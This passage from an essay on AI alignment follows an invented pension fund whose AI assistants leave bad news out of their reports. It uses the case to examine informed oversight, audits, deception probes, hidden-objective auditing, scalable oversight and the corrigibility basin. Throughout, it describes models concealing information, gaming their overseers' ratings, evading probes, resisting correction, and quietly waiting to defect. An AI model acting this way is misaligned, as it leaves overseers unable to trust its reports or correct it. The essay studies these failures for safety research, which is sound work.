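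Wei Dai's rule would help even less against omissions. An overseer can reject a strange action, but when A2 fails to mention the shipping company, its output looks exactly like that of a model with nothing to report.

### Universality

Christiano's standard for an overseer that knows enough is ascription universality, which he defines in *Towards formalizing universality*. Roughly, the overseer must know at least what the model knows. To make this precise, he takes the overseer's beliefs to be the answers it gives when questioned, and allows any reasonable method for identifying the model's beliefs, such as working out from a chess program's moves which positions it considers won. Whichever method is used, the overseer must know at least what the model is then taken to know.

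The comparison takes place from the viewpoint of an observer. Let E stand for the observer's expectations, E1 for the overseer's and E2 for the model's. The overseer dominates the model if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

An overseer dominates A2 if an observer, H, who learns what both believe would still take the overseer's estimate as the best guess. Suppose H wants to estimate the fund's loss on the shipping company, and learns that the overseeing team expects a loss of 5 million while A2's internal calculations imply 60 million. If H would still settle on 5 million, H regards the team as better informed. If H would move towards 60 million, H thinks A2 knows something that the team does not, so the team does not dominate A2.

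No fixed overseer can dominate every possible model. Christiano therefore looks for a family of overseers, each only slightly more powerful than the model it oversees. In the practical versions, the overseer can also use the model's internal workings and training data as hints. For example, the team could search the loan histories that A2 trained on, find that changes of auditor had preceded past defaults, and apply that rule to the shipping company. Christiano describes a similar process for a model that reasons from a few axioms. The process is harder if the model simulates a situation in fine detail, because the team has to translate the simulation into facts that people care about.

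He thought that none of the practical versions he listed was plausibly universal without a further mechanism. Access to a model's internal workings also helps only if someone can turn them into truthful statements. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call this problem central to aligning powerful systems.

The definition of universality treats the overseer's answers as its beliefs, and Christiano notes that this method doesn't work for someone who answers dishonestly. A copy of A1 that sees the missing 60 million and denies it counts as believing that nothing is missing, so a team with the habit is not universal. A universal team would protect the fund, but H would have to remove the habit to build one.

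H may also be wrong about whether the team is universal, since the definition depends on the observer's beliefs. Someone with complete faith in the copies could sincerely judge that they dominate A2. Christiano accepts that expecting an overseer to cope is weaker than knowing that it will. He considers this good enough because worries about AI safety rest on arguments that something will go wrong, and universality would answer those arguments. At the fund, however, H's faith in the copies comes partly from years of reports that left out bad news.

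### Rare but thorough audits

The FAQ's random audits, with their heavy penalties, work only if they sometimes expose an omission. Suppose that A2 leaves out 200 pieces of bad news in the course of training, that the team audits 1 percent of the omissions, and that an audit exposes the omission 90 percent of the time. The chance that the team exposes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.9)^200

or about 84 percent. This assumes that the audits succeed or fail independently, which stops being true if the auditors have the habit.

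| Share of audits that expose the omission | Chance of exposing at least one if the team audits 1% | If it audits 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.9% | 1.8% | 16% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, auditors can find 90 percent of omissions but conceal 99 percent of what they find. In the last row they conceal everything they find, so auditing every report would make no difference.

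Catching a single omission is more useful than the penalty it triggers, because H can then read the ledger, audit more heavily and question the earlier reports.

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, makes the penalty inversely proportional to the probability of detection, so that a forbidden action has a negative expected reward however rarely the audits catch it. Smooth reports earned 0.5 points more than frank ones on H's scale. If each omission has a 0.9 percent chance of exposure, the penalty must exceed about 56 points to outweigh that advantage. If the chance is 0.009 percent, it must exceed about 5,600 points. If the chance is zero, no penalty is large enough, and Saunders states that the scheme requires a chance above zero.

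He also assumes that the model understands the reward scheme. A network that learns only from the penalties it receives may never learn about one this rare. In the fund example, there is a 16 percent chance that A2 receives no penalty for any of its 200 omissions, in which case the size of the penalty does not affect its training.

Saunders points out that uncertainty can distort the incentives. A model that might plagiarize by accident does better to write about an obscure blog post than about Shakespeare, because so many books discuss Shakespeare that one of them may resemble its essay. The scheme also rewards a model for choosing actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden. A2 might report a missed payment, which appears in the ledger, but leave out a warning that reached the fund only by phone.

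False accusations also limit the size of the penalty. Suppose poor auditors notice 1 percent of omissions and wrongly accuse 1 percent of complete reports. They then penalise complete and incomplete reports at the same rate, so raising the penalty does nothing to encourage candour.

H might take comfort from a long record of clean audits. Hubinger works out how much such a record is worth if every action has the same unknown chance of being unacceptable, independently of the others, and the overseer starts out considering every value of that chance equally likely. After n acceptable actions, the probability of at least one unacceptable action among the next m is

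m / (n + m + 1)

After 10,000 clean reports, the chance of an omission in at least one of the assistant's next 1,000 reports would be about 9 percent. But a report counts towards the 10,000 only if the auditors would have exposed an omission in it, so clean audits by copies that share the habit don't count.

Hubinger also considers behaviour that appears only in situations an auditor can't produce. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of a certain enormous number that nobody has yet factorised. Relaxed adversarial training relaxes the auditor's task by letting it describe a kind of situation instead of constructing one. The overseer then examines the model's internal workings to judge how it would behave in that kind of situation. Hubinger concludes that the approach has little chance unless the overseer can read those workings.

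### When training finds the overseer's weak point

An audit deters a model that weighs the risk of exposure, but Wei Dai worried about a model that doesn't weigh it. Suppose a line of thought about some unrelated topic happens to trigger a flaw in how the overseer evaluates answers. The model earns a high reward, and training strengthens that line of thought. An overseer who searches the model's reasoning for a plan to attack will find none, because the pressure towards the flaw came from the training process. A1 learned its habit in much the same way.

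Hubinger replied in the same online discussion that this was a real concern, but he hoped the overseer could inspect successive versions and catch the weakness while it was developing. Even if the overseer was only uncertain whether a model was acceptable, the developers could retrain the model to be more transparent. Informed oversight would also rule out the many attacks that depend on the model knowing something the overseer did not.

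Wei Dai wanted a list of every possible class of attack and an argument that the overseer could catch each, because ruling out one class did not seem enough to him. When Hubinger said he expected the training process to be much less intelligent than the model, Wei Dai answered that even an unintelligent process would eventually find every flaw if it had enough computing power. Hubinger thought the process would find flaws slowly and continuously, so there would always be an earlier model whose amplified version could oversee the current one. Wei Dai doubted that future training methods would all be gradual, since people sometimes see where a process is heading and skip the steps in between.

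Wei Dai also pointed out that the overseer is not very intelligent in the early rounds. Hubinger agreed that the scheme relies more on the human at that stage. He expected the human to need interpretability tools (tools for understanding a network's internal workings) good enough to make sense of simple models without help from other models. When asked what looking for attacks would involve, he called it "the hard part" and a very open question.

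The fund's habit appears in round one, when H has only those tools and the copies of A0. And developers today would probably start from a large language model with billions of parameters rather than a simple model.

Retraining uncertain cases usefully shifts the burden of proof. H could refuse to give a 5 until a report shows the payment status of all ten loans, with the matching ledger lines attached, so A2 could no longer earn the top mark by saying nothing about the tenth loan. But if H lets copies of A1 decide whether the evidence is sufficient, they can say it is, and nobody remains uncertain. Hubinger expected the human to drop out of the process fairly quickly, once the model had learned to break down questions by itself. The fund would then lose the only overseer whose judgement did not come from the same training.

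Unlike Christiano, Hubinger preferred to have the model learn its answers by imitating the amplified team, with a separate check to make sure it was transparent. Wei Dai was much more optimistic about this version, because the model could no longer learn to exploit a flaw in how the team scores answers. As he understood the plan, though, Christiano intended to use reinforcement learning for the answers too. At the fund, imitation would stop H's ratings from directly rewarding smooth reports. It would not help once copies of A1 supply the team's material and the team writes smooth reports itself as a result.

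*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a 2023 essay from the research group FAR AI, extends the worry to most methods in which one model gives another feedback. Training then partly rewards a model for exploiting the one that judges it, and the adversary can be a relatively unsophisticated optimisation process.

### Experiments with auditors

Researchers have tested whether auditors can find a fault that someone else has planted. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the programs that score answers during training, would rate highly. They first trained it on documents describing invented biases in those programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited others that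 appeared only in the documents.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into more interpretable features. The team that failed could only talk to the model, without access to its internal workings or training data.

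This is encouraging for H, because the planted objective resembles the assistant's habit of writing whatever scores well. But the training data contained documents that described the biases, and no document at the fund describes H's dislike of bad news. Someone would have to infer it from thousands of ratings and know which reports had left something out.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeats the exercise on a larger scale. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as sycophantic deference or a secret political loyalty, which the model does not disclose when asked. The researchers gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and measured how often it identified the behaviour. The most effective tools used another model to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. Several tools that worked well alone did not help the investigator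 when it had to decide how to use them. Behaviours planted through example conversations were harder to find than those planted through documents. The fund's habit came from rated examples, so it may also be harder to find.

A linear probe is a simpler way to read a model's internal state. It computes a score from a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. A probe caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers in their tests when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat answers. They still judged the method insufficient as a robust defence.

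H could use a probe where a copy of A1 would be useless, because tact and a wish to please don't affect the probe's output. But most of its flags would be false alarms. If one report in 1,000 is deceptive, then among 100,000 reports a probe with these error rates would flag at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 1,000 honest ones, so only about 9 percent of the flags would be real. If H asks copies of A1 to sort them, the same habit could hide the evidence again. The probe may also miss the fault entirely, because it learned to recognise deceptive answers, and a habit of dropping a certain kind of sentence may not look like deception inside the network.

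H could also penalise A2 whenever the probe fires. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) tests this kind of training on a programming task where models can cheat by writing the expected test results into their code. Some models stayed honest. Others kept cheating, but their internal activity changed until the detector no longer flagged it, or they learned to give justifications for the cheating that prevented detection. A strong penalty produced honest models when the researchers also kept the model close to its starting point during training. H could therefore use one probe in training, but should keep a second one out of it so that its readings remain some evidence of what the model is doing.

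In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues treated oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past it. They measured skill with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point gap means the stronger player should win about ten times as often as the weaker. They estimated how success in four games depended on general ability, then calculated how likely a chain of overseers was to succeed if each model, once overseen, became the trusted overseer of the next. With a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia, 10 percent for finding malicious code, and 9.4 percent for a war game. Larger gaps made success less likely.

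These figures show what could happen if the team of H and the copies were weaker than the new model. They do not predict how well iterated amplification would work, because amplification is meant to make the overseer stronger than the model it trains. The calculation also assumes that a model which passes inspection deserves the trust it receives, and that each overseer is trying to win, but the copies of A1 are not trying to win.

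The human teams and the AI investigator were likewise free of the faults they were looking for. In an experiment closer to the fund's case, researchers would plant a habit of concealment in one model, train a successor to have it too, and give the successor's reports to two teams of auditors. One team would consist of copies of the faulty model, and the other of copies saved before the habit was planted. If the faulty copies exposed nearly as many omissions as the clean ones, the habit would not have spread from reporting to auditing, and a team of faulty copies could still catch it.

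## Whether agents that want to be corrected would repair themselves

Comparing copies and strengthening the overseer are ways to find faults without the model's help. Christiano hoped the model would help too. In 2017 he argued that an agent that wants its overseer to correct it would point out its own faults and help build successors with fewer of them, so developers wouldn't have to get the first agent exactly right.

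### Christiano's argument

The argument concerns an agent that acts on what its overseer wants at the time, rather than on a long-term goal of its own. Overseers generally want to stay informed and to be able to correct their AI systems, so the agent lets them. This needs no special mechanism. When H presses the off button, the agent stops because H wants it to stop. The rest of the argument has four steps:

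1. The agent's picture of what H wants is imperfect, and the agent knows this.
2. The agent also knows that H would like the picture to be more accurate. It can know this without knowing which parts are wrong.
3. Because it acts on H's wishes, the agent helps H find the errors, and it prefers to build successors that understand H better.
4. Each successor starts with a more accurate picture, and the same steps apply to it.

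Christiano concluded that developers only have to get close enough to corrigibility, because agents near the target lie in a broad basin of attraction. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a process ends up in the same place. Christiano compared AI systems that design their own successors to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the sides guide them back, rather than along a balance beam.

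The inductive argument for amplified oversight requires trustworthiness to pass intact from each model to the next. If the basin exists, trustworthiness can start out imperfect and increase, as it must for the system to recover from an early fault.

### Staying corrigible and becoming more corrigible

In a 2020 discussion of the basin, the commenter Vaniver separated two claims. The first is that a corrigible agent stays corrigible because it notices and corrects its own drift. The second is that a partly corrigible agent becomes more corrigible because its overseer wants it to. The pension fund needs the second claim to be true, since A1 already has the fault.

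An agent can be stable without improving. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described an agent that does whatever its supervisor wants, except cause the extinction of Amazonian frogs. The exception will probably never matter, so the agent looks more than 99.9 percent corrigible, but it would resist any attempt to remove the exception. Fellow researcher Rohin Shah thought an intelligent agent with a 95 percent correct definition of corrigibility would help its developers reach 100 percent. Byrnes accepted that this must be true for some meaning of "95 percent", and thought finding the right meaning would be very useful.

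An invented calculation shows how a basin can have an edge. Let e be the share of bad news that a generation of assistants withholds. H can correct only what gets through, so suppose that correction removes half of e(1 − e) in each round, while H's preference for smooth reports adds 0.1:

e(n+1) = e(n) − 0.5 × e(n) × (1 − e(n)) + 0.1

with e never rising above 1. If the first assistant withholds half of the bad news, its successors improve and settle at about 28 percent. If the first assistant withholds 80 percent, its successors get worse, and within six rounds they withhold everything. The edge of the basin is at about 72 percent. Even inside the basin, the habit never disappears, because H's ratings keep recreating it. And if the ratings added 0.13 per round instead of 0.1, there would be no basin at all. The successors of a completely frank assistant would also end up withholding everything.

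### Three forms of the habit

Whether the wish to be corrected would help the fund depends on why A1 leaves out bad news.

A1 may believe that H prefers not to hear about losses. H can ask whether the reports leave any out, and an agent that wants to keep H informed will say yes. H can then tell it to stop, but one instruction may not outweigh thousands of ratings. Suppose A1 has concluded from the ratings, at odds of 1,000 to 1, that H would rather not know, and that H is 20 times as likely to ask for full reports if this belief is wrong. One request lowers the odds to 50 to 1, and three lower them to 1 to 8, provided that each request counts as fresh evidence. A1 might also discount the requests, because many people ask for honest feedback and then resent it. H would do better to change the ratings as well.

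The habit may instead be a reflex that A1 does not notice. Training has made A1 less likely to write sentences about losses, much as a person may lower their voice when giving bad news without being aware of it. A1 may sincerely want H to correct it and still reply, believing it, that it leaves nothing out. It cannot act on its wish to be corrected until someone else supplies evidence. If H then shows A1 its report beside the bank's ledger, a corrigible A1 will help find the other omissions, so the repair may go much faster than it would with an uncooperative model.

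The worst case for the fund is a habit that has distorted A1's idea of what informing someone means. Suppose A1 has learned that a well-informed overseer has a calm, clear view of the essentials. By this standard, the report on nine healthy loans is excellent. If H asks for a successor that keeps people better informed, A1 will help train an A2 that writes even calmer reports. The third step of Christiano's argument still happens, but it makes the habit worse. The ledger alone won't correct A1's idea, because A1 can agree that it left out the 60 million and still think it was right to. H would have to ask for something that doesn't depend on the faulty idea, such as a list of every loan with a missed payment.

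### Learning to be corrigible in small pieces

Wei Dai doubted that iterated amplification could produce a corrigible agent at all. He had already objected that people who see only fragments of a task can't apply all they know, and *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* extends this objection to corrigibility. To help someone while leaving that person in control, people form a picture of the person, work out what a request means, and weigh it against the person's other interests, mostly by judgement they can't put into words. An overseer that works from fragments loses this judgement and takes everything too literally.

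The system could learn the missing skill later from books, recordings and conversations with people. But Wei Dai thought this would bring back the same dilemma, because large, rich exchanges might corrupt the people the system consulted, and small ones would leave out most of what it needed to learn.

Christiano replied that he did not expect a small core of reasoning to detect ambiguity reliably. He wanted a core that never works against the user's control, even as amplification makes it more powerful, and that gets better at understanding users. For example, the system should ask what to do given its best guess about the user's values, rather than which behaviour is best according to those values. The second question treats the guess as final, so an agent that pursues the answer may treat the user's corrections as an obstacle. Wei Dai later noted that he had not used "corrigibility" in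 quite Christiano's sense.

Lack of skill matters less now than it did in 2018, for the same reason that Rade's claim about behaviour without the concept matters less. A1 can probably tell that a lender would want to know about a default, but its ratings may keep it from using that knowledge when it writes to H.

### Whose wishes count

Stuart Armstrong argues in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) that keeping someone in control has no clear meaning until we know what that person values. In his example, an ageing billionaire is dividing his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. The billionaire won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the decision by choosing which photos to put on top. A good valet would bring a representative selection. But suppose the billionaire says that he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows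 that he also values flattery. Or suppose the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, which he misremembers. The valet could then serve the man as he is, as he was, or as he wrongly remembers being.

Armstrong considered forbidding specific kinds of manipulation, but thought this would be pointless if an AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour's pleasant conversation. He concluded that one has to judge corrigibility by its outcomes, which requires knowing what people really value, and that an AI that knew this could pursue those values directly. He still expected weaker forms of corrigibility to be useful for a time, like training wheels. H is in a similar position to the billionaire. H wants the fund to prosper but also dislikes reading about defaults, and the ratings record only the dislike.

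Christiano answered that H can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve. If the AI says it is trying to make H believe something, H can say that this is unwelcome, and it will stop. If it lies, further questions should reveal contradictions, unless its lies are elaborate enough to stay consistent. A series of such tests should show whether an AI is corrigible or is working hard to deceive people, and Christiano saw no middle ground. Another commenter likewise argued that corrigibility depends on motives rather than outcomes. An assistant that steers the billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs is corrigible if it does so because he is frugal, but not if it does so because such charities are easier for it to assess.

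Armstrong objected that truthful answers can mislead. An AI that was manipulating the billionaire could truthfully say that it was helping him write his will to the best of his abilities.

A1 is the kind of case that Christiano thought did not exist. If the habit is a reflex, A1 will sincerely say that it is trying to give H a clear account of the loans, and H will find no web of lies. Further questions help only if the habit doesn't affect A1's answers to them, or if H already knows about a loss that A1 should have mentioned.

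In the same discussion, Wei Dai asked whether an agent should be corrigible to the user it started with or to the user as they are now. Christiano chose the present user, since otherwise there would be no basin. Wei Dai replied that the AI can then move the basin by changing what the user wants, and that small errors in how it does this could compound. Christiano agreed that this was worth listing as a separate problem, though he gave it lower priority. After ten years of smooth reports at the fund, H may come to expect them. An assistant that follows H's present wishes has no reason to return to the standard H held in round one. H could guard against this by writing down that standard before training starts, with examples of losses that every report must mention.

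### Whether ordinary training would find it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a more basic objection in 2018. He accepted that corrigibility probably has a fairly simple core, but thought that training on human-labelled examples was very unlikely to find it. He compared a corrigible agent to a superintelligence that believes 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17) and reasons perfectly about everything that does not involve 51. Such a mind may be possible, but almost everything else it learns about arithmetic pushes it to give up the exception. Yudkowsky thought that learning to reason well pushes an agent away from deference in much the same way.

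He also argued that training an agent to do something produces an agent that mostly does it, with odd exceptions he called squiggles, like the slightly altered images that fool an image classifier. An agent with squiggles is not a neutral tool for training its successor. He thought the first agent in the chain would already have to be very capable, because a person of average intelligence could not build an aligned genius even in a thousand years.

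Christiano replied that he wanted training to impose corrigibility on every input, rather than relying on a model that had learned it in some situations to keep it in new ones. Training would use an adversary to search for inputs that cause trouble and tools for looking inside the model. He cared about how much larger a model would have to be to meet this extra demand. He also expected developers to experiment first on weaker systems, where failures would not be catastrophic. He compared the work to writing a cryptography library, which takes effort to get right but can then withstand stronger attackers if its users choose longer keys. He estimated informally that the chance that alignment scales in this way is more than a third, and took Yudkowsky's equally informal estimate to be below a tenth.

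Another participant suspected that the broad basin contains agents that only seem corrigible. Such an agent might devote 99 percent of its thinking to behaving well and 1 percent to watching for a safe moment to stop. Christiano said that such an agent was never in the basin. In his view, an agent has to do something distinctly bad to leave the basin, not just perform slightly worse, which gives an overseer something definite to look for.

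The fund's habit could develop without any plan to wait for a safe moment. But its training works against candour. Thousands of ratings teach A1 to write what pleases H, so frank reporting of losses would have to survive as an exception, somewhat as a belief that 51 is prime would have to survive as an exception to the rest of arithmetic.

### The many ways a mind can drift

Byrnes doubted even the claim that a corrigible agent stays corrigible. An agent keeps changing as it learns, reflects and undergoes further training, and it can change in perhaps a million ways. Calling corrigibility a basin implies that something would pull the agent back from every one of those changes. If each kind of change independently had a one in a million chance of escaping correction, the probability that at least one would escape is about 63 percent.

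In one of his examples, an agent studies psychology, realises how much its supervisor loves her best friend, and begins to care about the friend too. It is horrified that she might someday turn against the friend, so it resolves to obey the supervisor in everything except harming the friend. The agent is no longer corrigible, though it has no false beliefs and no wish to rebel.

Shah replied that a claim with many parts isn't necessarily improbable. That 1 + 1 = 2 implies that 1 + 1 is not 3, not 4, and so on, but one proof covers all these cases. Similarly, one argument might cover every kind of drift: the agent notices the change, knows that its overseer would not want it, and reverses it. If so, the 63 percent figure is meaningless, because the million chances are not independent.

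Another commenter argued similarly that most people would refuse a pill that made them slightly more willing to murder, especially if they expected to be offered more such pills. Byrnes answered that people are not warned when something is about to change their values. A newspaper article can change someone's moral views in a way they could not have predicted, and afterwards they may not want their old views back.

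Shah expected agents to get better at keeping their goals stable as they became more intelligent. A toddler given buttons that scramble its brain will press some of them, but an adult who knows what they do will leave them alone. Byrnes asked whether this ability would develop in time, since an AI may become capable enough for goal drift to be dangerous before it is capable enough to prevent it.

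Shah's reply is persuasive for drift that the agent can notice. But Byrnes also listed changes that escape the agent's self-monitoring, weaken it, or distort the agent's understanding of corrigibility. If the same argument covers every kind of drift, a single failure to notice drift can defeat it for every kind. A1's habit causes such a failure if it is a reflex or a distorted idea. Byrnes suggested a monitor that never changes, such as a saved copy of an earlier mind with the power to veto changes. Copies of A0 could serve as this monitor at the fund, at least in the early rounds.

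A commenter defended the basin by comparing an AI to a space probe that engineers can reach only by radio. As long as the probe accepts commands to reprogram itself, the engineers can fix almost anything, even an awkward programming language they chose earlier. Similarly, someone can politely ask an AI that obeys only polite requests to start obeying all requests. But if the engineers upload instructions that don't work, the probe stops responding to signals, however many good uploads came before. Byrnes agreed that most deficiencies can be repaired as the commenter described, but not all, so a system that runs for long enough will probably develop one that can't be.

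In the fund's case, H can retrain A1 at any time, but A1 reports that everything is normal, so nobody does.

### Making corrigibility the only goal

In 2024, MIRI researcher Max Harms proposed Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), in which developers train an AI to be corrigible and give it no other goal. The AI would regard itself as a possibly flawed tool and work to keep a particular person or group informed and in control. Harms compared corrigibility to the best qualities of a personal assistant in Shapira's *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a recorded conversation with former MIRI researcher Jeremy Gillen. He also distinguished corrigible systems from correctable ones. Developers can change GPT-5's weights because it is too weak to stop them, which doesn't show that it would let them if it were stronger.

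Harms thought an AI that was also supposed to be ethical might defend its flawed idea of ethics against correction. He had a similar objection to Christiano's version, in which corrigibility follows from caring about what people want. Suppose the AI overestimates how much people want happiness. If it reveals this mistake, people will correct it, and in its view they will then be less happy. It therefore has a reason to keep quiet, which is close to what A1 does.

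Developers following CAST would first train a model on examples of corrigible behaviour. They would then slowly expose it to new situations in a closed setting and retrain it whenever they found a lapse. Later, the AI would help find its own remaining faults. Harms expected a near miss to be recoverable because a mostly corrigible agent would let people change it. He also wrote that the plan could fail if a company saw a series of weak models behave well, grew confident, and released a powerful one whose corrigibility was only superficial.

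At the fund, H would rate reports by how well they kept H informed, not by how pleasant they were to read. Agents would then no longer learn from the ratings that H prefers silence. But H can judge only what H sees, so H might still give a 5 to a report that hid the shipping company.

Harms has since identified serious flaws in CAST. One was in the formula he had offered for an agent that empowers people. Suppose that people's actions reveal what they value, and let f(w, a) be the outcome that the agent brings about for someone whose real values are w but whose actions express a. In simplified form, the agent maximises the average of

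v(f(w, v)) − v(f(w, w))

where v and w are possible sets of values, drawn independently, and v(...) is how good an outcome is according to v. The first term rewards the agent for doing what people's actions ask for. The second was meant to be a baseline for having no power.

Suppose people are equally likely to want tea or coffee, and that the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The formula gives 0.5 to an obedient agent, which serves whichever drink a person's actions indicate. It gives 5.5 to an agent that does the same when actions and real values differ, but causes a disaster worth −10 to everyone when they match. In practice, people's actions nearly always match their values, so this second agent would nearly always cause the disaster. Harms had published the formula with a warning not to trust his mathematics, and few people had checked it closely. He noticed the error while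 working on a toy problem at someone's request, and now recommends discarding the formula.

Harms also came to think that the basin metaphor makes repair look easier than it is. Two minds can behave about equally corrigibly but work very differently. Perhaps no neural network can be perfectly corrigible, although many can come close. Developers would then have to switch to an almost entirely different design to make further progress, and a change that large could take them out of the basin. Harms still considers corrigibility a better target than human values as a whole, but he thinks it wiser not to build such systems yet.

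Researchers have hardly tested any of this. Harms told Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that essentially no empirical work had followed CAST, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) tests a method for a narrower problem, an agent's incentive to resist changes to its goal. The method rewards each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected all updates without penalty. Accepting an update then doesn't reduce the agent's reward, so it has no reason to resist. The method produced corrigible behaviour in small grid worlds and in language models that received the goal through a prompt. A modified version extends corrigibility to any new agents that the original agent creates. The method would be valuable against a model that resisted its developers. An assistant trained this way would accept every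 correction from H, but H would still have to know that something needed correcting.

### When the visible faults run out

Gillen (2025) argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that repeated testing and repair will soon fix every fault developers can see and then stop making progress. He agreed in the debate with Harms that corrigibility is a very good target, but he objects to the plan of reaching it by finding and patching lapses.

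He compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake. The builders will soon fix the leaks and the drag, but the ship must also survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. No test on the lake reproduces that, so they need a theory of waves, rust and stress to work out what to change. For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped to run perhaps ten large research projects, improved itself, and thought hard about its own motives. Developers have no comparable theory of how training affects behaviour in those conditions. The easiest way to remove a fault is to train against examples of it, but this may only teach the model to pass the tests. In that case, the training removes both the visible fault and the evidence that something is still wrong.

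Gillen gives habits as one example of what could go wrong. A person can spend years following a rule that pleases parents and teachers, then examine it and decide to drop it. An AI might stop deferring to people in the same way. It couldn't warn its developers beforehand, because it, like them, would only be guessing about what it would do later. The habit also might not appear in the AI's written reasoning until the AI started to question it. Gillen accepts that each patch improves the odds a little, but he expects the benefit to level off quickly and considers this approach almost certain to fail.

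One commenter thought the ship's builders had more options than Gillen allowed. They could soak spare joints in warm seawater to produce ten years' worth of rust in a month, then measure the joints' strength. They could also take the ship out to sea for half an hour on a calm day and study the readings. Gillen replied that extrapolating from safe tests to unsafe conditions requires a level of theory that AI research doesn't have.

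The same commenter argued that an AI which reasons well from evidence will always accept correction, because enough new evidence can overturn any belief. Even an AI with billion-to-one confidence about what people wanted, the commenter said, should start looking for a new explanation if they seemed truly frightened of it. Gillen objected that such an AI treats corrections only as information about what people want, so it stops deferring once it thinks it has learned enough. The commenter accepted this, but thought an AI would stop deferring only to people who kept making unreasonable demands. At the fund, a few frank instructions from H might look unreasonable to an assistant that had seen thousands of ratings that contradicted them.

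The most promising reply came from a commenter who asked why there could be no middle stage, in which an AI has begun to run into a problem but still wants to report it. Gillen agreed that such a stage was possible. An AI that deferred to its overseer only because the overseer knew more might notice that advantage gradually shrinking and report it. But he thought most cases would be more abrupt, because people who notice that a habit works against them usually change their minds about it at once.

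Another participant pointed out that people often keep a habit long after they stop approving of it. People who lose their religion also tend to do so in stages, with doubts that a pastor could notice and respond to. Gillen accepted the comparison and agreed that such intervention can sometimes work. But he added that the doubts may build up unacknowledged until a sudden crisis, and that an AI able to redesign itself could act on a change of mind much faster than a person.

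The fund example may have a middle stage too. A1 learns to soften bad news before it learns to omit it, and a softened report still mentions the shipping company. If H asked A1 at that stage to compare its latest reports with its earliest ones, a corrigible A1 could see that the later ones were gentler and say so. After a few thousand more ratings, the reports would leave out the company, and A1 might no longer mention the change.

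## Whether any iterative scheme can guarantee recovery

Voting, stronger oversight and corrigibility can all fail at the fund because nobody tells H that anything is wrong. A short argument shows that no scheme that relies only on what the models report can guarantee to detect the fault, even with better questions or more frequent audits.

### Two funds with the same records

Imagine two versions of the pension fund. At the sound fund, all ten of the largest loans are healthy and the assistants report honestly. At the faulty fund, the shipping company has stopped paying and the assistants conceal it, both in their reports and in their reviews of one another. The argument then runs as follows:

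1. Everything H sees comes through models that may have the habit.
2. The models at the faulty fund produce the same records that honest models produce at the sound fund.
3. H has some rule for deciding when to stop and repair the system. It can be as elaborate as H likes, and can include random audits, but it has only the records to work from.
4. The same rule applied to the same records gives the same decision, so

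P(repair | faulty fund) = P(false alarm | sound fund)

A rule that almost never leads H to disrupt a sound fund will also almost never lead H to repair a faulty one. To be certain of repairing the faulty fund, H would have to treat every favourable record as a reason to stop. This is an argument about the example, not a published theorem, and it depends on its assumptions.

The second step is the most demanding, because the concealment has to be perfect. Copies must give consistent answers to questions they did not expect, and the cash totals must still add up. Suppose each week carries a 0.1 percent chance of a slip that makes the two funds' records differ. The chance of at least one slip in ten years is then 1 − 0.999^520, or about 41 percent. With a weekly chance of 1 percent, it rises to over 99 percent. Even a small weekly chance of a slip will therefore probably expose the habit eventually,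 provided that H recognises the slip and that irreversible harm doesn't come first.

H's general knowledge can also break the match. If one loan in 100 normally defaults each year, a fund with 1,000 loans has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of a year without a default. Assistants that hid every default would stand out to anyone who knew the usual rate, though assistants that hid only three in ten might not.

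The argument also allows repairs that don't wait for a warning. H could discard the assistants every ten rounds and retrain them from scratch, whatever the records show. This treats both funds alike, as the argument requires, so the sound fund's assistants are retrained unnecessarily, but it may still remove the habit from the faulty fund.

### The diamond in the vault

The closest published problem is how to extract information that a model has computed but does not output. Christiano and colleagues call this eliciting latent knowledge, and illustrate it with the SmartVault, an automated building that guards a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video looks best. Many sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might replace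 the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the predicted video still looks fine. But the model could hardly have predicted that video without representing the replacement or tampering somewhere in its calculations.

The developers could add a reporter, a part of the network that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can only mark the answers in scenes they understand, so the developers train the reporter on scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. An honest reporter would say what the model has worked out. A mimic would work out what a person watching the video would believe, and say that. In these training scenes people believe the truth, so both give the same answers and get the same score. They differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, and nobody can mark those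 answers correctly.

Mistakes in the marking favor the mimic over the honest reporter. If people misjudge 10 of 5,000 training scenes, the mimic gets full marks and the honest reporter loses 10. Collecting more examples of this kind would not help the honest reporter, because the mimic would still match the marks at least as well.
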